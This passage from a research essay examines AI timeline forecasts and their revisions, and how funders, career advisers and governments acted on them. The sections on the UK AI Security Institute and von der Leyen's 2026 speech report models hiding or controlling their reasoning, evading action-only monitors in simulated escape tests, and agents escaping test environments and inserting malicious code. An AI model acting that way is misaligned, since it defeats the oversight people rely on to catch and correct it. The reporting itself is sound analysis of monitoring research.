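By August 2026 the group preferred another starting point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, which is how many times faster a lab's engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the gain above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and *d* is the doubling time in months, the wait is

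*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows how the date changes when one of his three numbers changes.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
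|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Replacing the engineers takes an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff imply | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |

The required uplift is the hardest number to justify, but changing it moves the date by only four months. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where changing the length of task that an Automated Coder must manage could shift the date by years. Most of the uncertainty now lies in today's uplift, which is at least a fact about the present but has become hard to measure. Filan says METR could no longer measure it properly because developers didn't want to work without AI, and METR thought its own low figures were underestimates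 for a similar reason. Staff surveys probably overestimate uplift.

The group also extrapolated AI revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. They share projections of chips, staff and research progress, so an error in those would move all three dates together.

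### Four revisions in a year

The group has published four new forecasts since December 2025. The table gives the date by which each forecaster thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving. In November all the forecasters said only that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027.

| Forecast in force | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
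| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the curve was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year gap to a smaller speed-up from AI before it could replace the coders, and about a year each to new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

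The largest change to the dates came partly from correcting a mistake. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the same effort gradually produces less progress. The model also had a bug in how it filled in the years between the present and the superhuman coder. Two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger known as titotal, had pointed out problems with the model. The group says these corrections changed its views more than new evidence about AI did, so the later dates were not a sign that AI had slowed much. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by two years, to 2030, and Lifland's by four, to 2035.

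Kokotajlo also wrote that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends held or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, though he thought it more likely that progress would slow in the next year or two. He added that he had private information and expected his next revision to move the date earlier. In theory, a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should already have done so.

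The date moved earlier in April 2026. METR had published an improved version of its measure, and new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project also pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some lab researchers the group respects had repeated even earlier predictions, and it gave these a little weight. Kokotajlo had named this kind of evidence in advance.

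The third revision, in August 2026, moved Lifland's forecast by about half a year and Kokotajlo's by slightly more. Brendan Halstead, a third member of the group, put the Automated Coder in January 2029. Lifland and colleagues also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, up from about 65% in April. In the scenario, superhuman coders go into wide use in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70–90% of that speed, that would happen between about May and December 2027.

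Each forecaster's range was much wider than the changes between forecasts. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. The forecasters assumed that labs would go as fast as technically feasible.

**November 2026.** Less than three months later, the group expected a SAR, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that overall AI progress was 1.7 times its historical rate. Part of that progress comes from adding chips, which AI coders do little to speed up. If half comes from chips, as in Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithms would have to be improving at 2.4 times their historical rate.

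Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The biggest correction in December 2025 had been to lower the estimated effect of early automation, and eleven months later the group concluded that it had underestimated that effect. The old model may have been closer on this point, though for bad reasons.

The group then forecast a SAR in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The most conservative of them extended the uplift that lab staff reported and did not allow for AI speeding up progress further. The group also kept only the AI Futures Model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of these reached a SAR by February 2027. When the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 times in May, the dates were later, because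 the speed-up grew less quickly in those runs than in most of the others.

February 2027 deserves little weight because it comes from keeping only the runs that match a surprising number, which selects the ones in which everything went fast. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the evaluations that METR's staff found useless are evidence against that. The later dates from the simple extrapolations are more credible because they don't require AI to be so good already, though most of them would also move later if METR's estimate proved too high.

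In eleven months Lifland's median for automated coding went from early 2032 to 2027 at the latest. His December range had barely allowed for that, with about a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027. The revisions show that a published median can move by several years in either direction within a year. The group corrects its errors publicly and usually says which evidence changed its estimates. The ranges are a better guide than the medians, and another revision is likely soon.

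### Checking the story against events

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave the most cautious of the timing forecasts for *AI 2027*. It expected the superhuman coder in 2032, because it thought research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow the labs. A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the date to 2031.

Several details in the scenario resembled real events. In the scenario, an AI learns to hack as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself in the scenario. The Pentagon also contracts directly with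 the leading lab in the scenario, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

Other details were wrong. In the story, officials sideline individual employees who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, the Defense Secretary declared all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because it had refused some of the Pentagon's terms. China drives much of the plot but had played little visible part in real events.

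FutureSearch admits that it cannot score a story for accuracy. The parallels are weaker evidence than they seem, because a long scenario contains hundreds of details and it is easy to notice afterwards the ones that came true. Lifland and colleagues' comparison of speeds is better evidence, since it sets predicted quantities against measured ones. Both kinds of check need a specific prediction. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the industry, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether it was right.

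### A plan with dates in it

The next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and describes a deal between America and China to delay superintelligence by ten years. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes a deal in which two countries send all new AI chips to licensed data centres that both can inspect, and trace existing chips through sales records. The writers estimate that tracing would find 98.5% of the existing chips. Labs keep building better models, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the labs pause at about the level of the best human experts and have those systems work on making superintelligence safe.

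The scenario sets the delay at ten years because longer delays bring other dangers. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse. The nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. Better chips would eventually let a small laboratory do the same.

The plan thus makes the date partly a political choice, which extrapolating time horizons cannot predict. The writers put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to an interview that Kokotajlo gave to the 80,000 Hours Podcast. One reader who commented on the announcement doubted that politicians would accept the writers' view of superintelligence by 2028, and argued that if they did, they would be more likely to seize the labs than to regulate them, which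 is close to what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

The November forecast creates a more immediate problem for Plan A. In that plan, a president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to seek the deal, and the inspection technology takes one to two years to prepare. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the decision comes too late. So in November the group called for the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow.

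### Readers in government

The best-documented reader of Kokotajlo's forecast in government is JD Vance, the American vice president. In May 2025, Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the forecast for a *New York Times* podcast, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Soon afterwards, Douthat interviewed Vance at the American embassy to the Vatican for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, and Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

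Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might carry on while America stopped. Some readers of the scenario were encouraged that he had not dismissed a pause, while others thought he had taken the scenario mainly as a warning about China. The text supports both readings, since OpenBrain's leaders race on with China only months behind. A politician who believes in the early date could conclude from the same story either that America should slow down or that it should hurry.

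## How have funders and career advisers acted on short timelines?

A foundation has to decide every year how much to give away and how much to keep, so it acts on some view of the future even if nobody writes that view down. The largest funder of work on AI's risks is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

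People often run together three reasons for a funder to spend faster. Each would stop applying under different circumstances.

| Reason to spend faster | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|
| Short timelines: transformative AI will probably arrive by 2030 | The expected date moves later |
| Leverage: early arrival may be unlikely, but money would do the most good if it happened | Early arrival becomes very improbable, or money turns out to do little good in that case |
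| Expected donors: others will soon give far more, so a grant is worth more now than in two years | The new donors do not appear |

### Open Philanthropy's earlier dates

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI's risks in 2015, long before its staff expected transformative AI soon. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a passage Open Philanthropy quotes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, described the early reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

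In 2020 the foundation asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She chose to forecast transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons such as the computing a human brain does while growing up or the computing that all of evolution did. She then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, to find the year when somebody could afford the training. The AI Futures Model has much the same structure but uses METR's time horizons in place of the biological comparisons.

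The central estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) was about 2050. When Cotra shared the report, she asked readers not to spread the key graphics, because the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Its staff have since given much earlier estimates.

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
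| 2020 | Cotra | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 |
| 2023 | Cotra | 50% by about 2036 that AI could do 99% of remote jobs |
| Spring 2026 | Hiring notice | "Quite plausibly only a few years" left to prepare |
| Autumn 2026 | Emily Oehlsen, president | Potentially within the next few years |

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave three main reasons for moving her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative. She thought labs might be able to train systems on short tasks, which takes less computing power than training on long ones. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast. Because the first reason is a change in definition, part of the ten-year shift did not come from new evidence about AI.

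The 2023 figure comes from a dialogue called *AI Timelines*, in which Cotra's median for automating nearly all remote work was 13 years away. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Open Philanthropy's long AI timelines were badly reasoned and determined where its money went. His main example is Cotra's report, and he invites readers to refute him. Her disclaimer counts against treating 2050 as the foundation's official view, and its funding of AI safety from 2015 plainly shows that it had not decided the problem could wait.

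Berger nevertheless conceded something close to part of the charge in early 2025, when he wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety research in 2024 and was now catching up. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff, disappointment with earlier grants, and the foundation's slowness to adjust as AI progress made such research more valuable. He did not cite long timelines, although someone who expected transformative AI by 2030 would presumably have been less patient about the hiring.

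### What changed when the dates moved

At the start of 2025, it was still an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. Berger partly answered it a year later in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He was struck by how much better people with short timelines had predicted events than he had. Each year he had half expected progress to slow down, but it had not. He added in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation is also how bubbles form.

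Berger gave no date. He described a diversified approach of funding work that would be useful in many different futures, and warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026. He preferred to build organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028.

That caution lasted about two months. In a hiring notice that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to give around $1 billion in 2026 to work on AI and on catastrophic biological risks. By the autumn, its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put the AI portion alone at more than $1 billion. Oehlsen wrote there that her timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, coding agents, the AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. The first three had also moved the AI Futures Project's forecast in April.

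| Year | AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | More than $150 million by autumn |

In August 2026 the foundation committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. For 2023, Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) cites an outside estimate of about $46 million for AI safety. That estimate may exclude some kinds of grant that the later totals include, so it is a poor guide to how much spending grew in 2024.

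#### Larger and faster grants

Technical safety research received $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Epoch's renewal was $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four years.

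Grants of two or three years run out before 2030, but the hiring they fund is still hard to reverse. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and would have to dismiss people if its next grant were much smaller.

The foundation has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the lead investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and the approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

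Shorter timelines have also changed the kind of grants the foundation makes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, explains that "as our AI timelines shorten" they spend more effort deciding which organisations ought to exist and finding founders for them. This takes more staff time per dollar, so they closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and wrote that hiring one fewer usually left that money unspent for another year.

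A commenter named Scott, who has sometimes evaluated grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted this. That fund hires temporary evaluators who move millions of dollars within a month or two, and he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A foundation staff member replied that some of those groups wanted other donors, some could only use more money in ways that fell below the foundation's standard, and some were waiting in a queue. The queue partly supports Scott's objection, because a funder that really has only a few years should be reluctant to keep good grantees waiting.

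#### How much depends on an early date

According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile of Claire Zabel, her Short Timelines Special Projects team looks for initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Such a team makes sense even if early arrival is unlikely, so its existence is better evidence that Coefficient Giving accepts the leverage argument than that it expects transformative AI soon.

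The other AI teams hedge across different dates, and Oehlsen thinks most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines. That seems likely for Epoch's data and for training researchers, but less likely for research tied closely to today's models.

### The donors who have not arrived yet

Oehlsen's second reason for speed is that she expects a wave of new philanthropy and wants organisations to be ready to use it. They need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years. This reason would hold even if transformative AI came in 2045.

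Smith reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) gives her range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

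Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or when. Berger said he had basically no idea how large Coefficient Giving might become, because the donors with Anthropic shares are a collection of individuals. They have no joint strategy, and therefore no joint timeline. Smith expects the OpenAI Foundation to be the other main channel for the new money. One of its large areas is AI resilience, and it hired one of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, which would be worth funding on almost any timeline.

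Coefficient Giving's spending on global health is the best evidence that short timelines only partly explain the speed of its giving. It had set aside $175 million for 2026 for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026). The case for preventing malaria does not depend on when AI arrives, yet this funding grew more than fivefold, while AI grants roughly tripled over the previous year.

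Moskovitz and Tuna also decided well before 2025 to give their fortune away within their lifetimes. When Tuna talks in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* about moving faster to spend it down, she regrets the delay in addressing lead poisoning.

A funder that expanded its grantees because it expected both short timelines and new donations could still be wrong about both. The expected donors are rich because investors value AI companies highly, and those valuations would probably fall if AI disappointed for a long time.

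### A funder without a date

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving everything away given his timelines, he answered, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain" (Tallinn, 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on.

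Tallinn's giving has followed his wealth. He pledged to give, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The minimum for 2024 was $42 million, and he gave $51 million. He has also argued that the world needs his giving more if AI advances faster. He would also have more to give if that happened, since he was an early investor in Anthropic. This is the leverage argument, and he can hold it without believing that advanced AI is likely to arrive early.

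The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds have tended to meet or exceed their estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reports that the round for the second half of 2023 distributed $21.3 million, against an estimate of $9 million to $21 million. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommendations for 2025, when the organisers had expected $10 million to $20 million. Some of the recommended money was conditional on grantees finding matching donations.

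More than half of the awards were below $300,000. The largest, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project. This made the donor an important backer of the best-known forecast that gives a date, though he has not settled on a date himself.

For 2026, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million and broadened its giving with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, worth $2 million to $4 million each. The call for the human enhancement round includes the question of what the next century of human self-enhancement could look like. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving was putting more of its effort into the next few years.

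### 80,000 Hours and the advice to move

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the announcement changed how it used its time more than what it believed was important.

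80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives the charity's reasons for the shift. AGI might come much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and the charity saw a window for influencing it before governments and companies settled laws and norms. It believed it could help more people use that window, but it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI well and keep up its other subjects.

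The charity kept its old articles online but stopped planning new ones on topics unrelated to AGI. It raised the standard for listing other jobs on its job board, and did less to build the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. It expanded its headhunting for AI roles. It also encouraged readers to ask whether their plans matched their timelines, though it did not think everybody should work on AI. An adviser's forecast can therefore influence the careers of people who have made no forecast of their own.

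Some readers wanted 80,000 Hours to say in advance what would make it return to its broader mission. A forum commenter, untanglerfish, proposed that it publicly commit to doing so if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours called its strategy a bet that might not pay off and said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. It also said its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high.

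After January 2026 the charity replaced "AGI by 2030" on its website with "AGI within the next decade", and said in a footnote that it now thought 2030 to 2035 more likely than any time before 2030. It gave neither period more than half of its probability. Because it puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below one half, 80,000 Hours does not have a short timeline for AGI. It did not return to its former range of subjects. A charity that expected AGI in 2033 would still have reason to act before the rules were settled, and AI had been at the top of its list for nine years before it reorganised.

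## Do governments and safety institutes plan on the same dates?

80,000 Hours could reorganise within months of changing its mind, but governments work more slowly. The European Union sets its budget for seven years at a time, and a law on AI can take years to write and years more to come into force. So when an official names a year in a speech, the government's plans may not have changed. An institution plans on a date only if a later date would have led to a different budget, rules or schedule, and there is little sign of that in what governments have published.

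### A year in a budget speech

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025) argues for a more flexible EU budget. Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budgets. According to a copy published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she said that officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, had allocated 90% of it from the start and had flexibility over less than 4%. During the negotiations, she said, they had thought that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

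Von der Leyen's date of around 2050 was a fair middle estimate in 2020, the year of Cotra's report, but her "next year" was earlier than the middle estimates of even forecasters known for early dates, such as Kokotajlo. By 2023 Cotra's median, for a somewhat different milestone, had moved about 14 years earlier, whereas von der Leyen's comparison implied a shift of 24 years.

Her argument didn't depend on the year she gave. She wanted a reserve because nobody could know what would happen next, and the speed of AI was a good example of that even with a wide range of dates. Taken literally, her forecast would have required much more than a reserve, because the next budget runs from 2028 to 2034 and AI would have been reasoning roughly as people do for two years before it began.

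### The Commission's evidence

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The answer took about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and it named four experts: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning professor at the University of Montréal.

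Only Amodei's public forecasts match von der Leyen's date. He wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. Altman suggested superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days", which means the early 2030s. Huang said in 2024 that AI might pass any test designed for people within five years. The first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which was published four months before the speech, treated slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as all possible. Together, these four sources give a range of a decade or more. Von der Leyen gave the early end of Amodei's range and left out his qualification that it could take much longer.

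RTÉ reported that ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, because at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT. The complaint was mainly about disclosure, but the link also suggests, though it does not prove, that somebody looked for part of the evidence after the request had arrived.

### The scientists' protest

On 10 November 2025, ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and the total had passed 200 a week later. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces part of the text. The signatories called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and said she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".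 They feared repeating such claims would damage the EU's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and feed a speculative bubble.

The passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources but omits the fourth, Bengio, who sells no commercial models. That he was also a source weakens the charge that the claim was marketing, although the other three stood to gain from it.

According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the next year. The spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". This position is better than the one in the speech, and it no longer commits to a year. The spokesperson could point out that AI which "approaches" human reasoning need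 not equal it, but von der Leyen had said "we expect", which sounds like a forecast.

The year she named is almost over, and events have supported her more than her critics. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which takes reasoning that very few people are capable of. The signatories' word "inaccurate" now looks wrong, but their objection to the Commission's method still holds, because the Commission had no way of telling a good lab forecast from a bad one. If its staff had picked Elon Musk instead of Amodei, the same method would have produced a forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

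### Did the Commission act on it?

In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) cite the European Commission's AI Continent plan, in which officials wrote that they expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, which asks organisations to consider AI in every strategic decision, and to its plan to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. They also cite Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said without giving evidence that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence.

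These examples are better evidence that lab language is entering official documents than that anyone is planning on 2026. If the EU triples its data centres by the early 2030s, they will be ready four to six years after von der Leyen's date, and it would want them anyway to depend less on American cloud companies. The Commission's chatbot project, GPT@EC, costs about €7 million over three years, which can be justified without any particular view of AGI. The opening of the Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) mentions an unprecedented pace and a window of opportunity but gives no date for the window to close.

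Nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies had complained that the technical standards were not ready. If the Commission had really expected AI to reason like a person in 2026, it would have been odd to free employers from those rules for most of the following year. It may have believed the date and cared more about competitiveness, but a simpler explanation is that the date in the speech did not affect its planning.

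### The same sources, in the other direction

In her annual address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again cited lab heads, this time as a reason for caution. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* that she warned of hacking on a new scale and of models that improve themselves. She said chief executives had told the Commission to slow down on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

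Even the slogan "Pacing the Frontier" came from the labs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, had signed a statement with that title, which asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Amodei used the phrase again in the title of his September essay, and Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied it almost wholesale. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, von der Leyen had also, in 2023, repeated the wording of an open letter about the risks of AI.

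She had better evidence in 2026, however. She cited agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and claims about past events are much easier to check than claims about next year. Outsiders could examine these incidents. METR, for example, had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents connected with Hugging Face.

The Commission's list of initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), commits it to bringing the main labs together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to pace development. The Commission will also work with like-minded countries on testing models, verification and early warning. Neither commitment includes a forecast. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the EU still had no answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control. Anyone who expected such a system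 in 2027 would presumably need that answer by now.

Her industrial strategy suggests an even longer timeline. In 2025 she called European AI essential to the continent's independence. A year later she said that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced models to get the greatest value from them, and promised to support their use in hospitals, farms and factories. That plan makes sense if most of the gains from AI come from years of gradual adoption. But if the leading lab automates its own research within a year or two, the country or company that owns the models could pull far ahead, and Europe would be in a weak bargaining position even if it used them well. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, makes a milder version of this point, warning that expertise in building advanced models compounds.

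### What the UK institute measures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, knows more about unreleased models than almost anyone outside the labs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests on more than 30 advanced systems and "an extraordinary pace of development". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the work as a way to cut through hype and find out what AI can currently do. It also mentions preparing for the possibility of rapid, transformative effects, but gives no year for them.

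AISI decides what to test, and when, based on models' abilities and release dates rather than a forecast. In an early account of its methods, it said it used the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which systems might be dangerous, and admitted that this could miss some. It tests models before release where companies allow it, and again afterwards. If progress stalled, AISI would have fewer new models to test but would not have to abandon a plan built around 2027.

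Some of AISI's measurements are very close to those forecasters use. In 2026, it found that the length of hacking task an AI can complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. This is METR's time horizon applied to cybersecurity. A forecaster would choose a task length that counts as dangerous and work out when the trend reaches it, but AISI publishes the trend and leaves that choice to its readers. Other trends are reassuring. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

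#### The December 2026 monitoring report

AISI's work on monitoring is the best clue to how soon it thinks trouble could come. For *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from labs, governments, charities and universities. They examined five sources of information about what an AI is doing, including its behaviour, the activity inside its network and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. They concluded that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people intervened.

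On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's tests of models before release had since found many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A model is monitorable if a monitor, often another AI that reads its actions and reasoning, can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. No other way of monitoring models can yet fully replace reading their reasoning.

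These researchers evidently expected slower change than they saw, as did Berger at Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project in 2026. But AISI's error was about how fast a measured quantity would change, and a few months of testing corrected it without requiring a view about AGI. The work would be worth doing on a slow timeline too, because agents that people use now have already misbehaved, once in AISI's own tests. Its value does depend on the kind of model in use. If labs switched to systems with no readable reasoning, much of the research on reading it would become obsolete, whenever that happened.

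In October, before that report, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had set out the institute's priorities. AISI wanted new controls inside the labs because progress in recent months had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and dangers were now appearing earlier, while labs were still developing a model. It proposed to work out these controls with companies as voluntary best practice that might later inform formal standards, which usually take years to produce. AISI is acting as though the next few model generations matter a great deal, but also as though there will be time afterwards to write those standards.

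### The American line

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, gave the clearest early date of any American official, though he had left office by then. He told Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. He disliked the term AGI, but the episode was titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. That title was much more definite than he was, and it made one former adviser's judgement sound like something the whole government knew.

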